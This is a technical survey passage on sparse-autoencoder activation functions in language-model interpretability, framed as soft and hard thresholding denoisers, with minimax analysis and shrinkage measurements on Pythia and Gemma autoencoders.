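| Moderate: μ → ∞, but more slowly than √(log(1/ε)) | Soft threshold at 2μσ, then multiply by a factor below 1 | Soft thresholding or a single factor alone saves much less, hard thresholding nothing |
| High: μ grows faster than √(log(1/ε)) | Hard threshold at σ√(2 log(1/ε)) | Soft thresholding matches it only to leading order |

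With a low signal-to-noise ratio, the best shrinkage factor is εμ²/(1 + εμ²), which has the same form as the best single factor for the Bernoulli–Gaussian signal. It reduces the error by about ε²μ⁴. The best rule for a sparse signal at this strength sets nothing to zero, because variance makes up most of the error and gentle shrinkage reduces the variance with less bias than a threshold does.

With a moderate ratio, the combined rule saves about 0.8ε²μ·exp(μ²). Guo and colleagues prove that no rule can save more than about ½ε²μ²·exp(μ²), so the combined rule may fall short of the best possible saving by a factor of order μ, which is small compared with the exponential. They expect better rules exist but do not identify one. Hard thresholding saves nothing here because, at any finite threshold, it does no better than always estimating 0 for some signal in the class.

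When the signal-to-noise ratio is high, hard thresholding reaches the smallest possible worst-case error, which is 2ε log(1/ε) minus a correction of 2εν√(2 log ν), where ν = √(2 log(1/ε)). Soft thresholding's correction is only 6ε log ν, so its error is larger. This is because bias is the main source of error at high ratios, and hard thresholding does not shrink the values it keeps.

These formulas are limits for extremely rare nonzero values and can be far off at realistic sparsity. With ε = 0.01, the formula for hard thresholding gives a worst-case error of about 0.002 in the high range, but the exact value that Donoho and colleagues computed without a strength limit is 0.0729. Soft thresholding's exact worst-case error is lower. By direct calculation, hard thresholding has the lower worst-case error only once nonzero values are as rare as roughly one in ten thousand.

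The way the best method changes with signal strength is more robust than the formulas. Guo and colleagues simulated signals of 500 and 5,000 numbers, with all nonzero values equal and the tuning chosen to minimise the error. In one setting with 5,000 numbers, about 6% of them nonzero, hard thresholding had the lowest error when the noise was small. Soft thresholding followed by multiplication by a factor had the lowest error at moderate noise, and multiplying by a single factor without thresholding did equally well at high noise.

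The Bernoulli–Gaussian example partly agrees. At s = 1, the best combination is a soft threshold of about 1.8 and a gain of 0.37, with an MSE of 0.046, so extra shrinkage helps. At s = 3, the best gain is 1.34, which undoes shrinkage. One difference is that soft thresholding alone still beats the best single factor at s = 1, with an MSE of 0.047 against 0.048. Even when s is small, a Gaussian slab occasionally produces values well above the noise that a threshold can exploit, while a signal whose nonzero values all equal σ does not.

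### Keeping the k largest readings

Hard thresholding can also use a fixed number of kept readings, k, instead of a fixed threshold. It then keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Among all vectors with at most k nonzero entries, the result has the smallest squared distance to the readings, because setting a reading to zero adds its square to that distance. The threshold lies between the kth and (k + 1)th largest absolute values, so it changes from one input to the next. TopK autoencoders apply this rule to their latents.

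When the number of nonzero values varies, the threshold moves in the wrong direction. The table shows 1,000 readings with s = 10 and k = 50, using the expected shares for a large number of readings. The last two columns give the total squared error.

| True nonzero values | Threshold from keeping 50 | Best hard threshold | Error, keeping 50 | Error, fixed threshold 3.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | none | 279 | 14 |
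| 20 | 2.12 | 3.54 | 233 | 51 |
| 50 | 2.56 | 3.26 | 155 | 107 |
| 100 | 6.78 | 3.02 | 806 | 200 |

If 20 values are nonzero, a rule that keeps the 50 largest readings also keeps noise, and about 33 of the 50 are false. If 100 are nonzero, it drops half of them, including some more than six noise standard deviations from zero. The best threshold falls as nonzero values become more common, because each large reading is then more likely to come from a nonzero value, but keeping a fixed number of readings raises the threshold.

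When exactly 50 values are nonzero, the best hard threshold, 3.26, keeps only about 38 readings. About 10 of the nonzero values are too close to zero to stand out, so keeping the 50 largest readings would include noise in their place. At s = 3, the best number to keep is 18, and keeping 50 raises the MSE from 0.147 to 0.253.

The size of these losses depends on how much the true count varies. If each of 1,000 values is independently nonzero with probability 0.05, the count has a standard deviation of about 7 and rarely leaves the range from 36 to 64. The rows for 20 and 100 matter when some inputs contain far more features than others. One advantage of fixing k instead of the threshold is that it selects the same readings if the signal and the noise both double. With twice the noise, a threshold of 3.26 would let through 10% of pure-noise readings instead of 0.1%.

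Weak signals cause the same difficulty in regression. Best subset selection picks the k predictors that together fit the data best, which reduces to keeping the k largest readings when the predictors are perpendicular. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, extend the limited-strength analysis to regression with random Gaussian predictors. They prove that in the low and moderate ranges of signal strength, the worst-case error of best subset selection, divided by the smallest possible worst-case error, grows without bound. The reason can be seen in the scalar problem, where the k largest noise readings each have a squared size of about 2σ² log(n/k), whereas returning zero adds a squared error of at most μ²σ² per nonzero value, and μ² is much smaller than log(n/k) in these ranges.

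A penalty on the number of kept readings can make the threshold move in the right direction, falling as more readings pass. Jiang and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive Threshold Estimation by FDR*, discuss an L0 penalty that grows by less with each additional kept reading, and the solution is hard thresholding. If the penalty is based on the false discovery rate, with a target rate of 0.1 and 1,000 readings, the threshold is 3.09 when 20 readings pass, 2.81 when 50 pass and 2.58 when 100 pass.

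Their theorems cover soft and firm thresholding at levels chosen from the readings in this way. In the limit of many readings, these rules reach the minimax error whether a single value is nonzero or any vanishing share of them is. The proof requires the output to change less than twice as fast as the reading, so it doesn't cover hard thresholding, whose output jumps at the threshold. Earlier work had shown that hard thresholding at these levels can miss the minimax error by a constant factor when the target false discovery rate is above ½.

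## Which denoiser does each sparse-autoencoder activation apply?

Current sparse autoencoders differ mainly in their activation function, the step that determines which latents are active on an input. ReLU has the shape of soft thresholding, and JumpReLU and TopK have the shape of hard thresholding. But the encoder scales and shifts each reading before the activation function, and the decoder scales the result again, so the same activation function can apply different denoisers.

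### Threshold, gain and offset

Take a single latent. Its reading y is the projection of the centred activation vector, v − b_d, onto the latent's encoder direction. If the encoder row has length g and the latent's bias is b, the value that enters the activation function, known as the pre-activation, is

u = gy + b.

The decoder multiplies the latent's value by a direction of length ℓ, so the latent's estimate, in the same units as y, is ℓ times its value. For a ReLU this is

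ℓ · max(gy + b, 0) = G · max(y − t, 0), where G = ℓg and t = −b/g.

With a negative bias, a ReLU latent therefore applies one-sided soft thresholding at t and multiplies the result by a gain G. For example, ℓ = 1, g = 1.135 and b = −2.04 give a threshold of 1.8 and a gain of 1.135, the best such combination for s = 10. A latent responds only to readings above its threshold, but a second latent with the opposite direction can handle negative readings.

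JumpReLU leaves the pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise. The latent's estimate is

G · (y + b/g) if y > (θ − b)/g, and 0 otherwise.

If b = 0, the latent applies the gated linear rule. With ℓ = 1, g = 0.9 and θ = 2.72, the threshold on the reading is 3.02 and the gain is 0.9, which are the values from Bayes' rule for s = 3. If b is negative, the latent also subtracts a constant from every reading it keeps. With g = ℓ = 1, θ = 1 and b = −2, it sets readings below 3 to zero and turns a reading of 5 into 3. A JumpReLU latent can therefore shrink values as a ReLU latent does, and with θ = 0 it is a ReLU latent.

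Training determines which of these settings is used. In the simplest case, the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so each latent contributes the squared difference between its reading and its value h to the reconstruction error.

### ReLU and gated autoencoders

When the directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty of the ReLU autoencoder makes max(y − λ/2, 0) the best value for each latent. The encoder can produce this value exactly, with gain g = 1 and bias b = −λ/2. The gain stays at 1 because the penalty applies to the value after the gain, so scaling a latent up to undo the subtraction would increase its penalty.

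Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each decoder vector so that training cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. Another option is to multiply each latent by the length of its decoder vector inside the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this version reparameterisation-invariant because rescaling the encoder and decoder by inverse factors no longer changes the loss.

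Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into two paths. A gate decides whether the latent is active, and a magnitude path decides how large it is:

h = 1[u_gate > 0] · ReLU(u_mag).

The two paths share a direction and differ only in scale and bias. The loss has three terms:

‖v − v̂(h)‖² + λ Σ ReLU(u_gate) + ‖v − v̂_frozen(ReLU(u_gate))‖².

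The step function in the gate passes no gradient, so the main reconstruction error can't train the gate's bias. The third term trains the bias by reconstructing the input from the gate's values, using a frozen copy of the decoder so that this term doesn't change the decoder directions.

Together, the second and third terms are the ReLU autoencoder's loss applied to the gate. With perpendicular directions, the gate's pre-activation is y − λ/2, so the gate opens when y exceeds λ/2. The magnitude path is trained only to reduce the main reconstruction error, so it returns y. The gated autoencoder therefore applies hard thresholding at λ/2, the same threshold the ReLU autoencoder uses for soft thresholding. When the gate and magnitude paths share encoder directions, a gated latent is also a JumpReLU latent whose threshold is the magnitude bias minus the rescaled gate bias.

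### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give each latent its own learned θ and minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active latents. If the directions are perpendicular, this gives hard thresholding at θ = √λ. When λ = 4, the ReLU, gated and JumpReLU designs all have a threshold of 2.

Training θ is difficult because a tiny change in it usually leaves the set of active latents unchanged, so the loss on a given input has zero slope. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because on some inputs the pre-activation lies right at the threshold. Its derivative with respect to θ is

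(E[2θ d·(v − v̂) | u = θ] − λ) · p(θ),

where d is the decoder direction and p is the density of the pre-activation. The expectation is the average reconstruction error that a latent right at the threshold removes. If this is less than λ, raising the threshold lowers the loss.

A straight-through estimator approximates this derivative during training by replacing the jump with a narrow window around θ. Only pre-activations inside the window contribute to the gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a window of 0.001 for activations normalised to a mean square of 1. Narrowing the window makes the gradient noisier but less biased.

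The L0 penalty has no gradient for any other parameter, so the encoder's scale, bias and direction are trained only on reconstruction error. The penalty therefore does not push kept values to be smaller.

### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the sparsity penalty. Their encoder computes

h = TopK(Wₑ(v − b_d)),

which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, plus an auxiliary term that revives latents that have stopped activating. There is no encoder bias, so a latent can't subtract a constant, and it applies a gated linear rule whose threshold moves from input to input.

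The decoder length can still change the threshold on the reading. Doubling g and halving ℓ leaves the gain the same but lets the latent enter the top k at half the previous reading. This rescaling is impossible if the decoder directions must have length 1.

Gao and colleagues also trained with TopK and then switched to a fixed threshold. The reconstruction error matched TopK's when the threshold let through fewer latents than in training, and was worse otherwise. Adding a second reconstruction loss for 4k latents, with a weight of 1/8, nearly removed the difference from TopK. They think using exactly k latents on every input is probably suboptimal.

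Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply TopK's limit to a whole batch. For n inputs they keep the nk largest values, so some inputs use a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the selection with a JumpReLU whose threshold is the smallest kept value, averaged over several batches. This threshold is fixed, whereas TopK's rises on the inputs that contain the most features.

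All BatchTopK latents share one threshold θ, while JumpReLU learns one for each latent. Separate thresholds help because the best threshold is higher for rarer features. A BatchTopK latent can raise its own threshold with a negative bias, but the bias also lowers every activation it keeps by the same amount.

| Design | Sparsity term | What sets the threshold | Rule with perpendicular directions |
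|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | λ × sum of latents | Encoder bias | Soft threshold at λ/2 |
| Gated | λ × sum of positive gate values | Gate bias | Hard threshold at λ/2 |
| JumpReLU | λ × number active | A learned θ per latent | Hard threshold at √λ |
| TopK | None | The input's kth largest value | Keep the k largest |
| BatchTopK | None | The batch's nk-th largest value, later one fixed θ | One hard threshold for all latents |

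TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly, while the L0 of a JumpReLU autoencoder depends on training. *Jumping Ahead* suggests a penalty on the squared relative distance from a target L0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used this penalty with a target of 256 while adding noise to the pre-activations. L0 fell to 203 and 122 at the two highest noise levels, and at another noise level it was 30% above the target.

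### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

JumpReLU and BatchTopK are the main choices. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They replaced the plain L0 penalty with

λ · (2/L*) · (L0 − L*)²,

where L* is the target, between 10 and 150. On an input with more active latents than the target, each additional one raises the penalty, and on an input with far fewer, an additional one lowers it. A second penalty discourages latents that are active on a large share of inputs. The decoder directions have length 1, and the encoder starts as their transpose but trains separately.

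*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. Its JumpReLU autoencoders follow a recipe from Anthropic that penalises tanh(c·hℓ) instead of the number of active latents. This penalty grows with size for small latents and levels off for large ones, so it shrinks large latents less. With λ = 4 and c = 1, an estimate of 1 is 0.84 below its reading, while an estimate of 3 is only 0.02 below. The release *a bunch of matryoshka saes* consists of BatchTopK autoencoders trained to reconstruct the input separately from each of several nested groups of latents (the first 128, the first 512 and so on).

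Older designs remain in use. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures superposition using ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and a decoder that is the transpose of the encoder. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) extends the gated design to latents that can be negative. Each latent is zero when its reading falls inside a learned interval around zero. Otherwise, it equals the reading times a learned gain, plus an offset. The thresholds at the ends of the interval only determine whether the latent is active.

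### Activations as proximal operators

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the activation functions from sparsity penalties. The proximal operator of a penalty R maps an input u to the z that minimises ½(u − z)² + λR(z). If z must be non-negative, the L1 penalty gives the one-sided soft threshold, the L0 penalty gives the one-sided hard threshold, and a limit of k nonzero entries gives TopK.

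The encoder comes from the proximal gradient method, which solves the sparse coding problem

minimise ½‖v − (Dz + b_d)‖² + λR(z)

by alternating between a gradient step on the squared error and the proximal operator. Starting from z = 0 with step size 1, the first iteration applies the proximal operator to Dᵀ(v − b_d), where D holds the decoder directions. Replacing Dᵀ and the constant with learned weights and a learned bias gives a sparse autoencoder.

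Stopping after one iteration leaves interference in the latent values. Suppose two directions have a dot product of 0.3 and only feature 2 is active, at size 1. The first gradient step gives latent values of 0.3 and 1. Without a penalty, a second step gives 0 and 0.91. Latent 1 falls to 0 because the second step subtracts latent 2's contribution to it. Zhu and colleagues leave encoders with several steps to future work.

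They also note that the soft threshold, max(u − λ, 0), becomes the ordinary ReLU as λ goes to 0. They conclude that a ReLU autoencoder corresponds to an L1 penalty whose weight goes to 0, while JumpReLU and TopK correspond to L0 penalties that do not vanish. They give this as the reason JumpReLU and TopK perform better.

The learned bias undermines this interpretation. The function max(u − λ, 0) with bias b is identical to a ReLU with bias b − λ, so the bias can absorb any value of λ. Training under the L1 penalty does shift the bias this way, to −λ/2 in the perpendicular case. With λ = 4, the ReLU and JumpReLU latents have the same threshold, but the ReLU latent subtracts 2 from every reading it keeps.

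The lemma also doesn't cover the gain, because its operators all have slope 1 on kept values. A gain below 1, such as the Wiener gain, corresponds to adding the quadratic penalty (σ²/2s²)z² to the L0 penalty. A gain above 1 corresponds to adding a negative quadratic term, which lowers the penalty on large values. The proximal account therefore explains the shape of each activation function, but the denoiser also depends on the scale and bias that training finds.

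Zhu and colleagues use the framework to propose AbsTopK, which drops the non-negativity constraint and keeps the k values largest in magnitude. They argue that non-negative latents split a two-sided concept, such as male and female, into two latents. However, in a blinded audit of their own design and the baselines, Wieciech and colleagues rarely found a nameable opposition between the two sides of a signed latent.

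### Rebuilding an input and recovering a signal

An autoencoder has no access to the clean value X, and its loss compares the reconstruction with the activation vector it received, including any noise. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore defines feature recovery as a separate condition, which holds only if the weights with the lowest reconstruction loss give latents equal to the true feature values, apart from their order and extra zeros.

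Suppose that the disturbance in a reading is noise that no other latent represents, and that the directions are perpendicular. Stein's lemma then connects the two errors:

MSE = E[(η(Y) − Y)²] + 2σ² · E[η′(Y)] − σ².

The first term is the latent's reconstruction error, and E[η′(Y)] is the average slope of the rule, including any jump. The table shows both errors for the signal with s = 3 and σ = 1, using two-sided rules.

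| Rule | Reconstruction error | Error against the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Return the reading | 0 | 1 |
| Posterior mean | 0.88 | 0.118 |
| Soft threshold at 1.66 | 0.90 | 0.139 |
| Hard threshold at 3.10 | 1.02 | 0.147 |
| Always 0 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

Returning the reading unchanged gives a perfect reconstruction but the largest error against the clean value, so only the sparsity term pushes the autoencoder to remove this kind of noise. A JumpReLU latent reaches the best hard threshold, 3.10, if λ is 9.6σ². Researchers usually choose λ or k to reach a desired L0, without estimating σ, so reaching that threshold would be a coincidence.

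Interference behaves differently, because the disturbance comes from features that other latents can represent. Suppose v is exactly a sum of features, and let eᵢ be the true size of feature i minus the value of its latent. With decoder directions equal to the true ones,

‖v − v̂‖² = Σ eᵢ² + Σ eᵢeⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum is the recovery error. If every other latent is correct, only one eᵢ is nonzero, and the reconstruction error equals the denoising error (h − X)².

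The two directions with a dot product of 0.3 show this. When only feature 2 is active at size 1, latent 1 reads 0.3. If latent 1 returns this reading, the reconstruction error is 0.09, which is also the recovery error. A threshold above 0.3 removes both. More generally, when the other latents are correct, the condition for the JumpReLU threshold becomes

2θ m(θ) − θ² = λ,

where m is the posterior mean. As λ goes to 0, this reduces to m(θ) = θ/2, the condition for the best hard threshold. In this idealised case the reconstruction error teaches the latent to denoise, and the L0 penalty raises the threshold above its best value.

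In practice, several latents are wrong at once, and their errors can cancel in the second sum. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, an active feature of size 1 gives readings of 1 on its own latent and 0.31 on each neighbour. If the encoder keeps all three and multiplies them by 0.84, the latents are 0.84, 0.26 and 0.26. The reconstruction is then exact, but the recovery error is 0.16. The correct code, with a single latent at 1, also reconstructs the input exactly, so only sparsity distinguishes the two. The wrong code has three active latents instead of one, and an L1 norm of 1.36 instead of 1. Both codes satisfy the constraint of a TopK autoencoder with k = 3, so its reconstruction loss does not favour the correct one.

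The smallest example is two features that share one dimension. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that gradient descent settles on opposite directions for them. If they are active at sizes 1 and 0.6, the activation is 0.4. One latent at 0.4 reconstructs it perfectly, but the estimates for the two features are then 0.4 and 0, both too low by 0.6.

If the limit on L0 is too strict, the correct directions can give a higher error than wrong ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for two perpendicular features and an autoencoder that may use only one latent at a time. In their example, feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, both features are active on another 40%, and all sizes are 1. With latents along the true directions, the expected error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent 32° towards feature 2 lowers it to 0.15. If the second latent can also move, the error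 can fall to zero, with the first latent representing feature 1 alone and the second pointing halfway between the features to represent the pair.

They also trained autoencoders on 50 perpendicular features with correlated activity, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder limited to 5 active latents had an MSE of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. With the limit at 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. When the 50 features had to overlap in 40 dimensions, the learned decoder directions were still least similar to each other when the limit was near the true L0.

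The sparsity term can also favour merged features when the limit is not too strict. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to represent them separately, with two active for a blue square. An autoencoder with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and activate only one. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the merged version has half the L0. If the directions are perpendicular and both features have size 1, its L1 norm is 1.41 instead of 2. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 can reconstruct every input perfectly by covering the whole space with directions, which reveals nothing about the space's structure.

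## Do JumpReLU and TopK remove shrinkage in trained autoencoders?

When feature directions are perpendicular, a ReLU latent trained under an L1 penalty subtracts a constant from every reading it keeps, while JumpReLU and TopK latents return the reading unchanged. In a real language model, the directions overlap and nobody knows the true feature values. Researchers therefore look for shrinkage indirectly, by measuring the length of the reconstruction, the effect of rescaling it, or the reconstruction error at a given L0.

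### Reconstructions that are too short

The simplest prediction comes from an autoencoder with one latent and one feature. Suppose the feature has size g on a share p of inputs and is absent from the rest, and the latent takes the value a when the feature is present. Many implementations average the squared error over the d entries of the activation vector, so with an L1 coefficient c the expected loss is

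p · [(a − g)²/d + c·a],

which is smallest at a = g − cd/2. The share p multiplies the whole expression and drops out, so a rare feature and a common one should lose the same amount. A feature weaker than cd/2 should vanish.

In early 2024, researchers tested this on Pythia-70m, a small language model with six layers. They trained L1 autoencoders with 2,048 latents on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. With d = 512 and c = 0.002, the formula predicts that every activation shrinks by about 0.51. On average, the reconstructions were less than 90% as long as their inputs in every layer except the last.

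To repair the shrinkage, they froze the encoder, so that the same latents stayed active on the same inputs, and trained other parts without the L1 penalty. Learning only one scaling factor per latent lowered the squared error by 6% and closed 16% of the perplexity gap, which is how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. Retraining the decoder directions and offset as well raised these figures to 8.8% and 24%. Continuing the original training for as long changed the error and the gap by less than 1%. Retraining any part of the encoder made many more latents active.

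| Layer | L0 | Length ratio before | Length ratio after retraining the decoder | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 3% |
| 2 | 17 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 3 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 4 | 39 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 6 | 81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12% |

The length ratio is a poor measure of how much harm the penalty has done. Layer 6 gained the most from retraining despite having no shortfall in length, and layer 1 gained the least despite a clear shortfall.

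A ratio below 1 is not always shrinkage either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who designed the gated autoencoder, point out that an imperfect reconstruction with the best possible scale satisfies

E‖v̂‖² = E‖v‖² − E‖v − v̂‖².

If the reconstruction misses 15% of the input's squared length, its length is about 92% of the input's. The ratios of 0.92 to 0.98 after retraining could therefore come from missing features, without any remaining shrinkage.

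### Why frequent features needed more rescaling

The one-feature formula also predicts that weakly activating latents need the most rescaling, because shrinkage removes a constant amount, which is a larger share of a weak activation than of a strong one. The rescaling factor should therefore fall as activation strength rises, and it should not depend on how often the feature occurs.

The first half held in layer 5, which the researchers analysed in detail. Weaker latents had larger learned scaling factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the logarithm of activation strength and the scaling factor. The second half failed because more frequent latents also had larger scaling factors. The correlation with the logarithm of frequency was +0.79, and +0.65 after controlling for strength. When the researchers measured the increase in activation instead, its correlation with strength was only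 −0.08, as expected from a constant shift, but its correlation with frequency was still 0.57. The most suppressed latents therefore tended to be frequent and weak.

The researchers discussed a second effect, regression dilution, which is unrelated to the penalty. In a linear regression, noise in the input variable lowers the fitted slope. A latent for a rare feature is more often active by accident, through interference from similar directions, so it is a noisier input to the decoder and should get a smaller coefficient. They reasoned that retraining the decoder could not undo noise from the encoder, so they still expected no link between frequency and rescaling.

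The scalar model suggests that dilution by false alarms could produce the observed link. With a soft threshold of 2, σ = 1 and s = 3, the threshold subtracts the same amount for every feature. But false alarms make up more of a rare latent's activity, which lowers the gain that brings its thresholded values closest to the true ones.

| Share of inputs with the feature | Best gain after soft thresholding at 2 |
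|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 1.08 |
| 5% | 1.37 |

Retraining the scale finds the best gain for each latent, so it should raise frequent latents more than rare ones even if the penalty shrank both by the same amount. The learned factor would then not isolate the penalty's effect. For a feature present on 0.5% of inputs, for example, the best factor is below 1 even though the latent subtracts 2 from every reading it keeps. The Pythia experiment could not test this explanation because it had no true feature values.

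### The reconstruction-bias measure

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that allows for the missing variance. Their relative reconstruction bias is

γ = E‖v̂‖² / E[v̂·v].

Multiplying all reconstructions by 1/γ gives the lowest squared error that a single scaling factor can achieve. A γ of 1 means no overall rescaling would help, and a γ of 0.8 means the reconstructions should be 25% larger.

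"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports γ for a one-layer model, five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. For the two larger models, it reports γ at the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. On Pythia-2.8B, γ is between 0.985 and 1.012 for all the gated autoencoders in the paper's tables. For the L1 autoencoders, γ ranges from 0.75 to 0.93 on attention outputs, except for one autoencoder with almost no active latents, which has a γ of 0.55. It ranges from 0.88 to 0.99 on MLP outputs and mostly from 0.92 to 1.02 on the residual stream.

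The table shows how the bias changes with sparsity for the attention output of layer 20 in Gemma-7B. Deleting this activation increases the model's loss, and "loss recovered" is the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. The L1 autoencoders have 50% more latents so that all the autoencoders take the same compute to train.

| L1: L0 | L1: loss recovered | L1: γ | Gated: L0 | Gated: loss recovered | Gated: γ |
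|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 69.0% | 0.72 | 10.1 | 84.0% | 1.00 |
| 25.1 | 83.0% | 0.79 | 22.8 | 88.2% | 1.01 |
| 50.3 | 89.5% | 0.84 | 55.2 | 92.7% | 0.99 |
| 148.6 | 95.0% | 0.87 | 178.0 | 94.7% | 1.00 |

A stronger penalty lowers L0 and increases shrinkage, as expected if shrinkage is a subtraction proportional to the penalty. The gated autoencoder's advantage in loss recovered is 15 points at an L0 of about 10 and disappears at the highest L0.

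Both patterns follow from how training sets the scale. Suppose we multiply all latents by a common factor near 1, which leaves the set of active latents unchanged. At the end of successful training, such a change cannot lower the loss. If the decoder offset is also at its best value, an L1 autoencoder must satisfy

1/γ = 1 + λ E‖h‖₁ / (2 E‖v̂‖²),

where h is the vector of latent values. Its γ is therefore always below 1. Without a penalty on the size of the latents the last term disappears and γ equals 1. This applies to the gated magnitude path, and it applies equally to TopK and to JumpReLU with an L0 penalty. A measured value near 1 confirms that the L1 penalty no longer affects the scale and that training converged.

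Some runs did not reach this state. In Gemma-7B, one L1 autoencoder had a γ of 2.18 and one gated autoencoder, with 285 active latents, had 2.56. An L1 penalty can't cause values above 1, so these two values probably reflect training problems. Rajamanoharan and colleagues claim only that gated autoencoders solve shrinkage "in typical hyper-parameter ranges".

Because γ is a single number for the whole reconstruction, it can miss a constant shift in individual latents. With s = 10, soft thresholding at 1.46 has γ = 0.88. Multiplying every latent by 1.14 brings γ to 1 but still leaves small values too low and large ones too high. The decoder offset can also hide shrinkage. If it accurately reproduces a large constant part of the activation, γ moves towards 1 even when the latents shrink as much as before. This may partly explain why L1 autoencoders had γ nearer 1 on the residual stream than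 on attention outputs.

### What a bias of 1 means for the true value

We know the true value X in the Bernoulli–Gaussian example, so we can compute γ against both the reading Y and X. The first, E[η²]/E[ηY], corresponds to what researchers can measure, provided that the disturbance is noise that no other latent represents. The second is E[η²]/E[ηX]. Each threshold in the table is the best one for its signal.

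| Rule | Against the reading, s = 3 | Against the true value, s = 3 | Against the reading, s = 10 | Against the true value, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hard threshold | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Posterior mean | 0.74 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

Hard thresholding has a bias γ of exactly 1 against the reading at any threshold, because each output is either the reading or zero. Against the true value, its output is 17% too large at s = 3, because it returns false alarms at full size and doesn't apply the proportional shrinkage that noisy readings need. The posterior mean has a γ of 0.74 against the reading, which is the measurable version, so it would appear to suffer from shrinkage. At s = 10 the two versions of γ nearly agree for both rules, because noise is a small part of each large reading.

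If the disturbance is interference that other latents represent correctly, training on reconstruction error compares each latent with its true value, so a γ of 1 indicates that latent values equal feature values. A trained autoencoder falls somewhere between these cases. γ can therefore show that the L1 penalty no longer shrinks the reconstruction, but it cannot show that latent values equal feature values.

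### Re-optimising the active latents

Gao and colleagues tested TopK for shrinkage in individual latents. They ran the encoder to find which latents were active on each input. Then, with the decoder fixed, they adjusted only the values of those latents, keeping them non-negative, to minimise the reconstruction error. If the encoder had shrunk the activations, this refinement should raise them.

Activations rose on average in ReLU autoencoders, while in TopK autoencoders they changed less, with no tendency in either direction. This is the most direct evidence that TopK removes the constant shift, because a shift in individual latents would appear in these changes even if a common gain kept it from showing in γ.

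The refined values can also be closer to the truth than the raw readings when active features overlap. If two features with a dot product of 0.3 are both active at size 1 and the decoder directions are correct, each raw reading is 1.3, but the joint fit gives 1 for both. With no other noise, correct directions and the correct set of active latents, refinement recovers the true values exactly as long as no active direction is a linear combination of the others. Refinement improved the reconstruction of TopK autoencoders as well as ReLU ones, so TopK latents still have size errors, but some are too large and others too small.

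When readings are noisy, refinement has the same weakness as γ. For a single latent with a perpendicular direction, it replaces any positive output with the reading. The posterior mean for a reading of 6 at s = 3 is 5.4, and refinement would raise that output to 6. On the same signal, refining the outputs of soft thresholding at 1.66 lowers the reconstruction error from 0.90 to 0.56 but raises the error against the true value from 0.139 to 0.473. The error against the true value rises because soft thresholding had kept the many false alarms just above the threshold close to zero, and refinement restores them to their full readings.

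### What closing the shift leaves behind

Gao and colleagues found that refinement closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between ReLU and TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result on the one-layer model. They froze a trained L1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for the magnitude of each latent. This removed the shrinkage but raised loss recovered only a little, leaving a large gap to the gated autoencoder. The remaining difference between the designs must come from the decoder directions, the encoder directions or the choice of active latents.

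Two results suggest that a strong L1 penalty damages the decoder's directions as well as the sizes of the activations. The gated autoencoder got worse when Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary loss change the decoder, which allowed the L1 penalty to influence its directions. They also discarded the encoders and chose each input's latents from a fixed decoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search. Gated decoders generally gave slightly better reconstructions than L1 decoders. The best L1 decoder came from an autoencoder with about 99 active latents, and it roughly matched the best gated decoder, which came from one with about 20. Even when the search could use only 10 latents, a decoder trained with about 100 active latents did better than one trained with 10.

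Which latents are active also matters, because much of a ReLU autoencoder's L0 comes from very small activations. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and then applying TopK or a fixed threshold sometimes worked better than training it with a penalty strong enough to give the same L0. The weak penalty subtracts less from the activations, and the later threshold removes the small ones.

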